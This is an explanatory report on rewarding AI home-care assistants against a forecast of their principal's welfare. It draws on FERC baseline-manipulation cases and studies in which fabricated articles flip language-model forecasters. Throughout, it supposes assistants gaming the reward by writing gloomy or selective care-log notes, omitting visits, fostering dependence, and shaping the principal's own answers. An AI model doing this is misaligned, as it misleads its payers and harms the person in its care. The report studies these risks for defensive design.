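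|---|---|
| Kept in, no correction | −1,570 |
| Left out | −2,387 |
| Kept in, full correction | −1,677 |
| Kept in, with its own mix built only from unaffected countries | −1,394 |

Nobody knows the true figure. The estimate that leaves Austria out looks worst, because the remaining mix tracked West Germany before 1990 with more than twice the error. The corrected effect on Austria was −254 dollars, but a placebo test could not distinguish it from noise. As with bad controls, removing the affected case didn't remove the problem. A payer who excludes everyone near the principal may have to compare her with people whose lives are quite different from hers.

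### When forecasters learn from people who already have assistants

Frozen inputs don't protect the forecast if the forecaster's rule was fitted to contaminated data. The values of α and β above came from people who never had an assistant. Suppose the operator refits the forecaster a few years later, when half the people in its records have assistants that each add 6 points. If the records don't show who has one, the forecaster will predict 59 for someone who would score 56 alone, and an assistant that adds 6 points will get credit for only 3. If everyone in the records had an assistant, the forecast would be 62 and the assistant would get no credit.

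A single assistant among thousands barely affects the refitted rule. But if one company runs the same model in thousands of homes, the model's combined behaviour can move the forecast considerably. An improvement the company makes everywhere this year will be partly included in the reference by next year, as in the ratchet effect, even if each principal's own history never enters her forecast.

Machine-learning researchers study a related problem called performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it later encounters. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, these pupils graduate. A model trained on those outcomes without a record of the help would learn that such pupils do well on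 their own.

The survey distinguishes two goals for a model in this position. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each candidate is tested on the data its own use would produce. A payer instead wants an accurate prediction for a world without assistants. A forecaster can reach a stable point and predict current records very well, but still wrongly predict what would have happened without the agent.

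How retraining behaves over many rounds is the subject of Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. In the simplest version of his model, people's average outcome is a stable part *s*, which has nothing to do with the prediction, plus a feedback strength *b* times the prediction in use. Each retrained model predicts the latest average, so

next forecast = s + b × current forecast

If *b* lies between −1 and 1, the forecasts settle at s/(1 − b), wherever they started.

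In Hardt's model, people respond to the prediction itself. An assistant that always does its best doesn't respond to the level of the forecast, but one with a capped reward might. Suppose the payer caps the credited improvement at 6, so every assistant works until its principal is 6 points above the forecast. Half the people in the records have assistants, and everyone would score 56 without one. The first forecast is 56, so people with assistants reach 62, and the refitted forecast is 59. Their assistants then work until they reach 65, and the next forecast is 60.5. The forecasts settle at 62, which matches the average score in the records but is 6 points too high for a person without an assistant.

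Hardt also shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to recover the feedback strength, b. Here the forecast rose by 3 and then by 1.5, so b = 1.5/3 = 0.5, the share of people with assistants. The stable part, 59 − 0.5 × 56 = 31, is half the no-agent outcome plus half the 6-point margin, so the no-agent outcome is (31 − 3)/0.5 = 56. A payer who knows the margin would get the same answer from the later, contaminated forecasts of 59, 60.5 and 61.25.

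This method stops working if conditions change between rounds. If the share of people with assistants rises from 50% to 60% before the next refit, that forecast becomes 61.4 instead of 60.5, and the two increases are 3 and 2.4. The same calculation then gives b = 0.8 and a no-agent outcome of 47, which is 9 points too low. Hardt proves more generally that when the feedback or the stable part varies over time, successive changes no longer isolate the feedback unless the analyst knows something about how they vary. The method would therefore be unreliable in a market where AI assistants are spreading and improving.

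If the records do show who has an assistant, the operator can train the forecaster only on people without one. That works as long as such people exist for every kind of principal, which Caetano and colleagues also require. Once nearly everyone of the principal's age and health has an assistant, the few without one may be unusual in ways the records don't capture, such as distrust of technology or a large family nearby.

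### Never deployed, or withdrawn from today

Even with perfect data, the forecast depends on whether "no agent" means that the assistant never arrived or that it has been here all along and disappears today. If it means the assistant disappears today, an assistant that teaches the principal a lasting routine gets little reward, as the medicine example showed. Worse, an assistant that makes the principal dependent on it gets more reward, because she really would do worse if it left.

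Suppose she would score 56 if she had never had an assistant. One assistant does everything for her, and she scores 60. But she has forgotten how to reorder her prescriptions, and the friend who used to drive her to the shops has stopped calling, so she would score 46 if the assistant left today. Another assistant practises these tasks with her. She scores 62 with its help and would score 61 if it left.

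| Assistant's approach | Score with assistant | Credit if "no agent" means never deployed | Credit if it means withdrawn today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does everything for her | 60 | 60 − 56 = 4 | 60 − 46 = 14 |
| Practises with her | 62 | 62 − 56 = 6 | 62 − 61 = 1 |

Every forecast in the table is exactly right, including the 46, so a check on the forecaster's accuracy would find no false entry or gloomy self-report. But the reward measured against the withdrawn-today reference is fourteen times as large for the worse assistant.

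*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) analyses a similar choice in research on side effects, the unwanted changes an agent causes while doing its task. The method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward based on the distance between the present state of the world and a baseline state, and the paper compares three baselines.

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that would have happened anyway. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent with this baseline takes a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it.

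The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. It corresponds to "never deployed", and Krakovna and colleagues mention a version in which the AI system was never turned on. The baseline's weakness is what they call offsetting. In their example, an agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would otherwise carry it to destruction. The agent takes the vase off, collects the reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase is broken in the baseline and the agent would be penalized for keeping it whole.

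The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action. If each step is a month, this is close to "withdrawn from today". The penalty counts each change once, when the agent makes it, so the agent has no reason to put the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues favour this baseline, combined with a suitable measure of distance.

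A payer has reason to choose differently, because the credited improvement rewards a better outcome, whereas their penalty discourages distance from the baseline. The assistant would lose its credit if it returned the principal to 56 after helping her, so it has no reason to offset its help. But the stepwise baseline's weakness still applies. Krakovna and colleagues point out that when an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next comparison, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the broken vase. They don't discuss people who become dependent on an agent, but a lost skill can enter the withdrawn-today reference in the same way. Each month's forecast starts from the skills she has left, so the losses that the assistant caused in earlier months are already part of it.

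The proposed solution is to compare two imagined futures, called inaction rollouts. One starts after the agent's action and the other starts as if it had done nothing, and in both the agent stays inactive from then on. If an assistant's reward were calculated this way, it would lose points for creating dependence as soon as it did so. Suppose taking over a user's errands this month adds 4 points now but lowers what she could manage alone by 2 points in each of the next five months. The assistant's reward would be 4 − 10 = −6. A lesson that adds 4 points now and in each of those five months would earn 24 immediately. However, the forecaster would have to predict two futures every month, and the assistant would lose points for losses that never occur if it stays.

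The never-deployed reference avoids rewarding dependence but doesn't penalise it. While the assistant remains, her score of 60 earns 4 points, however helpless she would be without it. The loss lowers the reward only if the payer keeps measuring and paying for some time after the assistant leaves.

This reference is also harder to forecast. In the third year, the forecaster must predict three years of a life that nobody observed, largely from information available on the first day. A payer can test the withdrawn-today forecast by pausing the assistant for a month and recording how the principal copes. For the principal whose assistant does everything, a pause would confirm the forecast of 46, but nobody could still tell from her records that she would have scored 56 if the assistant had never come.

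## Have parties paid against a measured baseline been caught shaping it?

Grid operators have for years paid customers for using less power than a measured baseline, and regulators have accused several of those customers of shaping the baseline. The best-documented cases come from New England in 2007 and 2008. ISO New England, the region's grid operator, paid factories and other large users for drawing less power from the grid on weekdays under its Day-Ahead Load Response Program. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets, later concluded that a paper mill, a consultant and the consultant's firm had collected money for reductions that never happened.

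The payment rule closely resembles the one for the home-care assistant:

payment = price × (baseline − metered use)

The baseline is an estimate of the power a factory would have drawn without the programme, which nobody can observe. The factory's case differs from an AI assistant's only in the direction of the incentive, because the factory earned more when its baseline was high, while the assistant earns more when the forecast of its principal's welfare is low.

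### How the operator built the baseline

ISO New England calculated each factory's baseline from its electricity meter. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against the mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, sets out the rules:

- For the first five business days after a factory joined, the operator averaged its use in each hour of the day.
- After that, it updated the baseline daily, taking a weighted average of the previous baseline and the new meter reading.
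- It skipped the update on any day for which it had accepted the factory's offer to cut its use.

Skipping those days avoided the ratchet effect. Otherwise, a factory that really cut its use would have lowered its own baseline by doing what the programme paid it to do. But the rule also let a factory keep its first baseline indefinitely if the operator accepted its offers every day.

Factories made their offers a day ahead, at a price between $50 and $1,000 per megawatt-hour. If the market price was higher than a factory's offer, the operator accepted the offer and paid the market price. In an example from FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), a factory with a baseline of 19 megawatts (MW) draws 16 MW, so the operator pays it for the 3 MW difference. Over the programme's 11-hour day, from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., that comes to 33 megawatt-hours, for which the factory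 is paid at least $1,650.

The meter recorded only power from the grid, so a factory with its own generator could change its reading without changing how much electricity it used.

### What happened at the two mills

Lincoln's mill in Maine used about 20 MW when fully running. It bought most of this from the grid and produced the rest with a steam-powered generator. On each of the five days that set its baseline, in late July 2007, Lincoln turned the generator down by about 3 MW shortly before 7 a.m. and turned it up again just after 6 p.m. This raised its grid use from about 16 MW to about 19 MW during the hours used to calculate the baseline. The replacement power cost about $10,000.

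Lincoln then went back to running the generator as usual. Its grid use returned to its ordinary level, which now looked like a reduction. The operator paid $5,015 for the first day.

To keep getting paid, Lincoln needed the operator to accept its offers. It confirmed with Constellation NewEnergy, the company that had enrolled it, that accepted offers would freeze the baseline. It then made an offer on almost every working day until early February 2008, nearly always at the $50 minimum. Market prices were higher, so the operator rejected its offers on only seven days, five of them because Lincoln had missed the deadline. Over the six months, the baseline fell from 19.39 MW to 17.73 MW.

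Without the freeze, most of the false reduction would have disappeared within a month of working days. Suppose each update weighted the old baseline at 90% and the new reading at 10%. If a mill that normally draws 16 MW had a baseline of 19 MW, the baseline would be 3 MW too high at first, about 1 MW after ten updates, and less than 0.4 MW after twenty.

The other mill, Rumford Paper Company, was much larger. It used about 95 MW when fully running, and its own generator could produce up to 110 MW. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against Competitive Energy Services (CES), the consultant's firm, Richard Silkman, who ran CES, approached Rumford's parent company about the programme in the spring of 2007. CES then proposed that the mill run its generator at a lower level during the five baseline days and draw more power from the grid. Silkman and the mill expected the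 extra power to cost about $120,000, and he told the mill it could earn this back within a week. The operator paid $36,193 for the first day. At that rate, the mill's 85% share would have covered the cost in four days.

| | Lincoln | Rumford |
|---|---|---|
| Grid use on baseline days, outside programme hours | about 16 MW | about 5–10 MW |
| Grid use on baseline days, in programme hours | about 19 MW | 30–45 MW |
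| Cost of the extra grid power | about $10,000 | about $120,000 |
| Total paid by the operator | $445,901 | $3,336,965 |
| The mill's share | $379,016 | $2,836,419 |

Lincoln's share was about 38 times what it spent to raise the baseline, and Rumford's was about 24 times. Constellation and CES took the rest of the payments, and electricity customers across New England paid the cost.

### True readings and a false baseline

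In FERC's account, the meters correctly recorded how much power each mill drew. The operator applied a published formula to those readings and didn't profit from high baselines. The readings were misleading only as evidence of what the mills would have drawn without the programme. A Lincoln witness testified that the mill probably wouldn't have turned its generator down if it hadn't been taking part.

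The baseline was vulnerable because its five days of readings came after the factory had joined, when it knew how the operator would use them and could still influence them. Freezing the baseline afterwards only preserved the distortion. Readings from before the mills had heard of the programme would have been safe from this tactic, and some existed. CES itself argued that Constellation was in the best position to judge the baseline because it had Rumford's earlier meter data.

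A longer window would also have helped. Raising the baseline cost Lincoln about $2,000 a day. If the operator had averaged a whole year of about 250 working days, the same tactic would have cost about $500,000, more than Lincoln received from the programme. The short window let Lincoln raise the baseline cheaply, and the freeze then kept it high. A forecaster that relies heavily on an assistant's first few weeks of records would have the same two weaknesses.

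The hourly readings contained a clue, because Lincoln's grid purchases jumped at 7 a.m. and fell at 6 p.m. on all five days even though its electricity use hardly varied between day and night. But the operator's formula averaged the readings regardless of why they had changed. When Rumford's generator failed in November 2007, the operator even advised CES to reset the mill's baseline to the July level. CES later cited this advice as an endorsement, but FERC answered that the operator hadn't known how the July readings came about.

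### The argument over what was normal

Lincoln admitted turning the generator down but denied that this was fraud. It argued that no rule defined "normal" operation and that nobody had told it how to treat its own generator when setting the baseline. It also said the generator was too unreliable to count as part of normal operations. It claimed that running the generator was already a form of demand response, and that the right baseline was therefore the mill's grid use with the generator turned down.

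FERC rejected all of this. The procedure only required a factory to run as it usually did, and turning the generator down only in the hours that counted toward the baseline made no economic sense. FERC's enforcement staff also pointed out that between April 2006 and July 2007 the generator had only five outages unrelated to mill downtime or a scheduled overhaul. FERC held that a company can commit fraud without breaking a specific rule of the programme.

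CES's harder objection was that nobody could say what Rumford's normal baseline was. The mill both bought power from the grid and sold power to it, and the amounts changed greatly from hour to hour. CES said it had based its advice on an existing procedure for running the generator at different fuel and power prices. It also argued that the operator had received something for its money, because the mill had offered capacity to the grid.

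FERC found that the mill would have run its generator at a higher level during those five days if CES hadn't advised otherwise. It didn't need to calculate the correct baseline to reach that finding. Similarly, a payer can show that an assistant moved a forecast without knowing what the principal's welfare would have been.

That was relatively easy to show at Rumford because investigators had emails and sworn testimony, and the mill had spent about $120,000 on power that it could have produced more cheaply itself. An assistant that writes gloomy entries in a care log spends almost nothing, and its tone could plausibly reflect innocent caution.

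The parties also disputed intent. In its separate order against Silkman, FERC relied partly on two warnings from January 2008, a letter from Constellation to all its customers in the programme and a presentation by the grid operator. Both described customers who had inflated their baselines. FERC found no evidence that Silkman then asked either organisation whether his advice was sound, and the offers continued. Silkman replied that the letter wasn't specific to Rumford and that his advice during two generator breakdowns showed he had acted in good faith.

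FERC wasn't persuaded, even assuming he could have obtained larger payments during the breakdowns. It noted that a party committing fraud may pass up some gains to reduce the risk of discovery. A payer who checks an assistant's credited improvement for implausibly large jumps would miss an assistant that held back in this way.

### Penalties and settlements

FERC ordered all three parties to pay in August 2013. Rumford had already settled in March of that year, and FERC said in the CES order that it was making no findings about the mill's conduct. *FERC Orders Civil Penalties and Disgorgement for Manipulation of ISO New England*, a note by the law firm Akin Gump, puts the settlement at a $10 million penalty plus repayment of the mill's $2.8 million share, but the Portland Press Herald reported $3 million. According to both, Rumford neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

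| Party | What FERC ordered in 2013 | Final settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Lincoln | $5,000,000 penalty and $379,016 repayment | 2016: the same amounts, as claims in its bankruptcy |
| CES | $7,500,000 penalty and $166,841 repayment | 2020: $708,159 penalty and $166,841 repayment |
| Silkman | $1,250,000 penalty | 2020: $600,000 penalty |

FERC's commissioners disagreed about the penalties. Akin Gump reports that Commissioner Cheryl LaFleur thought the calculation for Lincoln and CES counted the duration of the conduct twice. She and Commissioner John Norris also objected to the size of Silkman's penalty, because he might have to pay part of his firm's penalty as well.

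None of the three paid within the 60 days allowed, and FERC took them to federal court in December 2013. Lincoln filed for bankruptcy in September 2015 while the case was pending. In its 2016 settlement, Lincoln admitted the facts about the generator and the offers but neither admitted nor denied that they amounted to fraud. FERC acknowledged that Lincoln probably could not pay in full and left the bankruptcy court to decide how much it would pay.

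The case against Silkman and CES ended in November 2020, more than thirteen years after the five days in July. The Energy Bar Association's *Compliance and Enforcement Committee Report* (2021) records that they agreed to pay $1,475,000 in instalments over seven years, again without admitting or denying the allegations. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2020* gives the breakdown shown in the table. The total is about a sixth of what FERC had ordered, but almost nine times what CES had received from the programme. Because both lawsuits ended in settlements, only FERC has made a finding of fraud.

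### How the operator repaired the programme

By January 2008, the operator had told participants in a presentation that several of them had learned to profit from an inflated baseline that never changed. Some had used more power while the operator was measuring the baseline, and others had generated less of their own. The presentation doesn't show how common the practice was, and enforcement cases can't show it either, because they include only the customers who were noticed.

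The operator raised the minimum offer instead of redesigning the baseline formula, which it expected to take between several months and more than a year. The minimum went from $50 per megawatt-hour on February 8, 2008, to $121 on February 11, and then followed fuel prices. Factories could no longer count on the operator accepting their lowest offer every day. When the operator didn't accept an offer, it updated the baseline with that day's reading, which would gradually correct a false baseline. Lincoln's last accepted offer was for February 7.

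After this repair, an inflated baseline didn't last as long, but a factory could still inflate it during the first five days. The repair also brought back some of the ratchet effect, because more of a factory's recent readings counted towards its baseline. The programme expired in May 2012.

### Later cases

Companies have since shaped other kinds of reference figure in energy markets, or been accused of it. The case most like an assistant that writes the log its forecaster reads involved Emera Energy. The independent monitor of New England's power market kept a reference figure for the fuel cost of a gas-fired plant affiliated with the company. Emera could ask for a higher figure if it supplied evidence, such as screenshots of gas prices from a trading platform. According to the Energy Bar Association, little gas was traded at that location, and sometimes there were no suitable prices to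 show. Emera's gas desk then posted its own offers to sell gas, and the company submitted screenshots of them. FERC's staff identified sixteen instances of this between August 2015 and November 2016.

The screenshots showed offers that really had appeared on the platform, but those offers were poor evidence of the market price because the company that wanted a higher figure had made them. Emera reported the matter itself and settled in 2020, agreeing to pay a $5,000 penalty and repay $14,120 plus interest, without admitting or denying a violation.

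Three more cases appear in FERC's list of enforcement actions:

- In June 2025 Green Plains, a company that traded natural gas, settled an investigation into whether it had sold gas at a loss, or for almost no profit, to benefit its financial positions. It paid a penalty of $927,900 and neither admitted nor denied a violation. Like the mills, it was suspected of accepting a loss in one place to gain more in another.
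- In April 2026 the owners of two New York power plants admitted several violations. These included running summer capability tests in configurations that differed from how they expected to operate, and selling more capacity than they should have. As with the mills' five baseline days, the measurements came from a period that didn't represent ordinary running.
- Also in April 2026, FERC ordered American Efficient and related companies to pay a penalty of $722 million and to return about $410 million. It found that they had collected payments for an energy-efficiency project that didn't actually reduce energy use.

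The American Efficient case is by far the largest, but it concerns a different failure. FERC's summary describes payments for savings the project didn't cause, and doesn't mention anyone altering the measurements behind a baseline. Two large settlements over payments for reduced electricity use, with Big River Steel in 2023 and Linde in 2024, may not involve baseline manipulation either, since FERC's summaries don't mention inflated baselines.

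These cases all involve companies, and none involves an AI agent or a forecast of anyone's welfare. They are good evidence that a reference figure can go wrong even when its operator is independent and its data are accurate. They are weaker evidence of how often an AI agent would exploit such a figure, because the people at Lincoln and CES understood the baseline formula and could plan around it, whereas training can lead an agent to lower a forecast without any plan.

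Another difference is that a company may hold back because it fears an investigation, even one that takes years, whereas a training algorithm responds only to the reward it receives. A fine on the developer years later would come too late to change what the agent had learned. Whoever provides the reward would have to correct it before training on it.

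## How easily can written material move a forecaster built on a language model?

In two studies from 2026, one fabricated news article was often enough to turn a forecast from "probably no" to "probably yes", or the reverse. An agent that writes notes, messages and summaries about its principal can change the text a language-model forecaster reads far more easily than the mills could raise their baselines. Nobody appears to have tested this on forecasts of one person's welfare, so the evidence comes from questions about elections, matches, share prices and other public events.

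### How these forecasters work

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a system that many later ones resemble. It takes a yes/no question and works through five steps:

1. A language model writes search queries, some for the question itself and some for smaller questions that bear on it.
2. The system fetches news articles from before the forecast date.
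3. A model rates each article's relevance, and the system drops those with low ratings.
4. A model summarises the remaining articles.
5. Models read the summaries, reason in writing and give probabilities, which the system combines into one forecast.

Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. In Halawi and colleagues' test, the best model without articles scored 0.208. The full system, which had articles and extra training, scored 0.179, and the combined forecasts of human participants scored 0.149.

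Newer systems search more widely. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several agents search independently, each choosing its next query based on what it has already found. A supervisor model then looks for disagreements between the agents and runs further searches to settle them. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) describes xAI's simpler Grok system, which gives one model the question and some search tools, generates eight forecasts and averages them.

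These designs work well on public questions. *ForecastBench* (2024) is a regularly updated test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. This comparison relies on extrapolation because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

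A payer could apply the same design to a principal's records. To estimate how she would have scored this month without the assistant, the forecaster might search the records for her sleep, appetite, falls and visitors. The search would return care-log entries, messages and monthly summaries, most of which the assistant may have written.

Such a forecaster would also have less to check the text against, because there is no market on how one person would have fared without her assistant. On questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, Alur and colleagues found that search improved the Brier score from 0.116 to 0.085. Giving the model the current market price instead of search results improved it to 0.103, because the price reflects much of the news. They warn against assuming that systems with access to prices will do as well where no prices exist.

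### One false article among millions

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested an attacker who can publish articles but cannot see or change the forecaster, its searches or its instructions. They took 500 ForecastBench questions with known outcomes and built an archive of 17.4 million news articles. To keep the outcomes hidden, they let the forecasters retrieve only articles that a web crawler had collected in the 60 days before the forecast date. The forecasters followed Halawi and colleagues' steps and ran on small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

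A language model wrote the false articles, each supporting either "yes" or "no". Lu and Zhang then counted how many forecasts crossed 50% towards the attacker's side, out of those that had started on the other side. These are the results for one forecaster when the attacker wanted "yes":

| Articles added per question | Eligible forecasts that flipped | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
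| 5 neutral | 30% | 0.04 |
| 1 fabricated | 56% | 0.13 |
| 5 fabricated | 74% | 0.22 |
| 10 fabricated | 89% | 0.27 |

The neutral articles covered the same topics but gave equal weight to both sides, and they still moved some forecasts. With five articles, the slant accounts for 44 of the 74 percentage points. Lu and Zhang didn't test a single neutral article, so it's unclear exactly how much of the 56% came from the slant. When they ran the forecaster twice with nothing added, 12% of forecasts flipped by chance.

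Reading more genuine news also raised the model's forecasts. The average forecast was 0.20 when the model read no articles and 0.46 when it read three to five, although only 15% of the questions resolved "yes". If a welfare forecaster had the same weakness, an assistant could shift its forecasts just by writing more about a subject, without stating anything false.

The false articles easily passed the relevance filter. They averaged 5.8 on its six-point scale, compared with 3.4 for genuine articles, because the attacker had written them for the question. When they made up at least three-quarters of the articles the forecaster kept, its probability rose by 0.39. Attributing them to a major news agency rather than an obscure website made no difference, so any list of approved sources has to be applied outside the model.

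One attempt to make the forecaster more careful made it easier to move. Lu and Zhang told it to weigh base rates heavily and distrust speculation, and tightened the relevance filter. Without false articles, its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.184. But five false articles moved its forecasts by 0.22 more than neutral articles did, compared with 0.18 for the original version. The stricter filter had removed more genuine articles than false ones, so false articles made up most of what the forecaster still read.

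All these forecasters were poor to begin with. Answering 15% to every question would have scored 0.127, better than any of them. A stronger model might have given the false articles less weight.

### Stronger models and deployed systems

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tried a similar attack on five recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. They used 183 questions about share prices and 308 prediction-market questions about sport, politics and the economy. For each question, they chose in advance which way the attacker would try to push the forecast, then had another model write one report of an invented event. In an example about Disney, the report described a surprise $2.5 billion fine.

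They first placed the report at the top of the five passages the forecaster read. This reversed 82% of the share-price forecasts that had pointed the other way, and 74% of those on prediction-market questions, where the rate ranged from 51% in sport to 88% in politics.

The false report changed the forecaster's decision on 64% of the share-price forecasts and 52% of the prediction-market forecasts. Some forecasts would have changed anyway. When Zhang and Stadie reran the share-price questions without the false report, 17% of the forecasts that had opposed the attacker reversed by chance. On the prediction-market questions, the figure was 5%, taken from runs in which the system searched but did not find the report. When they put a genuine article in the false report's place, it changed the decision on 22% of the share-price forecasts and 17% of the market forecasts. Most of the effect therefore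 came from the invented event.

Next they added the report to a news archive and let each system search as usual. The systems included versions of the AIA Forecaster and the Grok system rebuilt from published descriptions.

| Questions | System | Reversed when the report was placed in front of it | Runs in which its own search found the report | Reversed using its own search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
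| Share prices | Single search | 80% | 17% | 33% |
| Share prices | AIA Forecaster | 54% | 88% | 33% |
| Share prices | Grok system | 93% | 90% | 41% |
| Politics | Single search | 88% | 33% | 31% |
| Politics | AIA Forecaster | 63% | 98% | 63% |
| Politics | Grok system | 77% | 97% | 74% |

The more elaborate systems found the report in about nine runs out of ten because they send many different queries. The AIA Forecaster was harder to sway once it had the report, mainly because each of its agents read about 22 passages instead of five. On share prices, 33% of its opposing forecasts reversed, the same rate as for the single search. Most of the AIA Forecaster's reversals were an effect of the report. Most of the single search's were chance, since it rarely found the report and about 20% of its opposing forecasts reversed even when it hadn't.

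The choice of model mattered more than the choice of system. When Zhang and Stadie ran the AIA Forecaster on Grok 4.20, the forced report reversed 96% of opposing forecasts instead of 54%. Grok 4.20 is far larger than any model Lu and Zhang tested, so this result counts against the hope that better models would resist.

The rebuilt systems searched archives of only about 3,000 to 4,500 passages, so the false report competed with far fewer passages than it would on the open web. The nine-in-ten figure may therefore be too high for a live news forecaster, but a small archive is more realistic for a forecaster that searches one person's care records.

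### Can the model recognise a false report?

Zhang and Stadie also showed four of the models each passage on its own and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the false reports as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine passages. At those rates, a forecaster reading five passages, one of them false, would flag nearly three on average, about two of them genuine.

A model has no knowledge of events after its training ends, so it can't check whether a new event happened. It can still pick up some signs that a passage is false. When the models were told that exactly one of five passages was false, they identified it 94% of the time, but a forecaster in ordinary use doesn't get that hint.

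The forecasters also rarely raised doubts while forecasting. The invented event was the stated reason for 95% of the single-search forecasts, and only 6% of the written explanations questioned whether it had happened. The AIA Forecaster's supervisor raised doubts more often, noting in 29% of attacked runs that the event came from only one report or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor's forecast replaces the agents' average only when its confidence is high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs.

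A welfare forecaster would have the same difficulty with a note that the principal slept badly on Tuesday and skipped lunch. The entry is plausible, recent and impossible to check from general knowledge. A model that discounted it would probably discount many honest entries too.

### Why average accuracy hid the harm

Nobody could have detected the attack from the forecaster's overall success rate alone. The forecaster predicted the direction of share prices correctly 52% of the time with the false report and 48% without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The results were very different when the questions were split by whether the attacker had guessed correctly.

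| Direction the false report favoured | Questions | Correct without the report | Correct with the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned out right | 96 | 46% | 86% |
| Turned out wrong | 87 | 50% | 15% |
| All questions | 183 | 48% | 52% |

The attacker had to choose a direction before the price moved and was right about half the time. The forecaster mostly adopted the attacker's guess, so its gains when the guess was right offset its losses when it was wrong. Anyone trading on its forecasts would mostly have bet in the direction the attacker chose. Zhang and Stadie found the same pattern on share-price questions from ForecastBench, where accuracy fell by 25 percentage points when the report was wrong and rose by 29 when it was right.

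Steering a forecaster can even improve its average score. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, five articles arguing for "yes" worsened the first forecaster's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.451, but five arguing for "no" improved it to 0.217. The forecaster's probabilities averaged 49%, but only 15% of the events happened, so false news that lowered its forecasts brought them closer to the truth on average.

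The same thing could happen in home care. Suppose the principal would score 56 without the assistant, but the forecaster predicts 60. If gloomy notes lower the prediction by 4 points, it becomes exactly right, and an accuracy check would show an improvement. But the assistant has gained 4 points of credit from the notes, and it would gain more by pushing the forecast down to 50.

A payer is even less likely than a trader to notice that written material has moved a forecast. A trader can eventually check the forecast against share prices, but nobody observes what would have happened without the agent. The payer can test the forecaster on people who have no assistant, but that won't show how an assistant's notes affect the forecast. The with-and-without comparison that both studies used avoids this problem because it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

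### From public news to one person's records

The attackers in both studies were outsiders who knew the question but couldn't see what the forecaster retrieved and got no feedback on whether an article had worked. An assistant writes in the principal's records every day, often as part of its job, and the forecaster may have instructions to read those records. The tests that gave the forecaster the false report are therefore a better guide to this case than the tests in which it had to find the report by searching. If developers train the assistant on the credited improvement, the assistant also gets the feedback that the outsiders lacked.

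Public events usually attract several independent reports, which can make a false one harder to find. Zhang and Stadie saw this on questions about whether a price would be above some level on a given date. The single-search system found the false report in only 5% of cases because so many genuine price reports ranked higher, although the false report reversed 88% of opposing forecasts when the forecaster was made to see it. A private care record may contain no second account of what the principal did on a given day. In Lu and Zhang's results, the forecast moved furthest when the attacker's articles made up most of what the forecaster read, which could be the usual situation with a care log.

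Other differences may make welfare forecasts harder to move. A forecaster could start with the principal's scores from before the assistant arrived, and a long numerical history might limit how far a few notes can shift the result, though neither study tested this. The effect was also weaker for longer-range forecasts, and many welfare forecasts would cover a month or more. On ForecastBench's share-price questions, the false report reversed 72% of the single-search systems' opposing forecasts at seven days and 54% at thirty. The rates for the AIA Forecaster were 53% and 38%.

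The percentages don't transfer because both studies mainly counted forecasts that changed sides, which a forecast on a scale from 0 to 100 can't do. The assistant would also earn credit for shifts too small to have counted as reversals.

Neither study tested selective but truthful notes, which an assistant might produce more readily than false ones. The genuine articles in Zhang and Stadie's control were recent news, not chosen to favour one answer. The nearest evidence comes from *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026), which studied real news about the war in Ukraine. On 65 questions about who would control a given place by a given date, three models without news put the chance of Russian capture an average of 2.0 percentage points above the market price. When they also read English-language news and related material, the gap grew to 3.4 points.

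When the added material moved a forecast towards capture, the move was wrong 64% to 72% of the time, but only three of the 65 questions resolved "yes", so upward moves were likely to be wrong whatever caused them. On questions about diplomacy, the same kinds of material did not make forecasts worse. Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the overestimate for all three models, although the gains in accuracy were uneven. The shifts were small, but they came from ordinary coverage that nobody had chosen in order to mislead a forecaster.

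An assistant's omissions may be harder to detect than its fabrications. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested a small forecasting model by adding fabricated evidence to the material it read and by removing real articles. The model's written reasoning concealed the influence of the fabricated evidence in only 2.9% of cases. In 23% of the cases where they removed an article that had strongly affected the forecast, the forecast changed but the reasoning didn't. If a welfare forecaster behaved similarly, an assistant could lower the forecast by never recording the sister's weekly visits, and the written explanation might not change.

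## What if the forecast rests on what the principal says?

The principal may be the only one who knows how well she slept, how lonely she felt or whether her pain got worse. Her monthly score from 0 to 100 will therefore probably come from a survey she answers herself, and a forecaster that ignores what she says will miss a lot. But she talks to the assistant every day, so the assistant can influence both her survey score and what she tells the forecaster's operator.

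Suppose the operator interviews her at the start of each month and she answers the survey at the end. Write *r* for the error the assistant causes in her interview answers and *m* for the error it causes in her survey score, both in points. Write *k* for the number of points the forecast moves when her interview answer moves by one. Then

credited improvement = true effect + m − k × r

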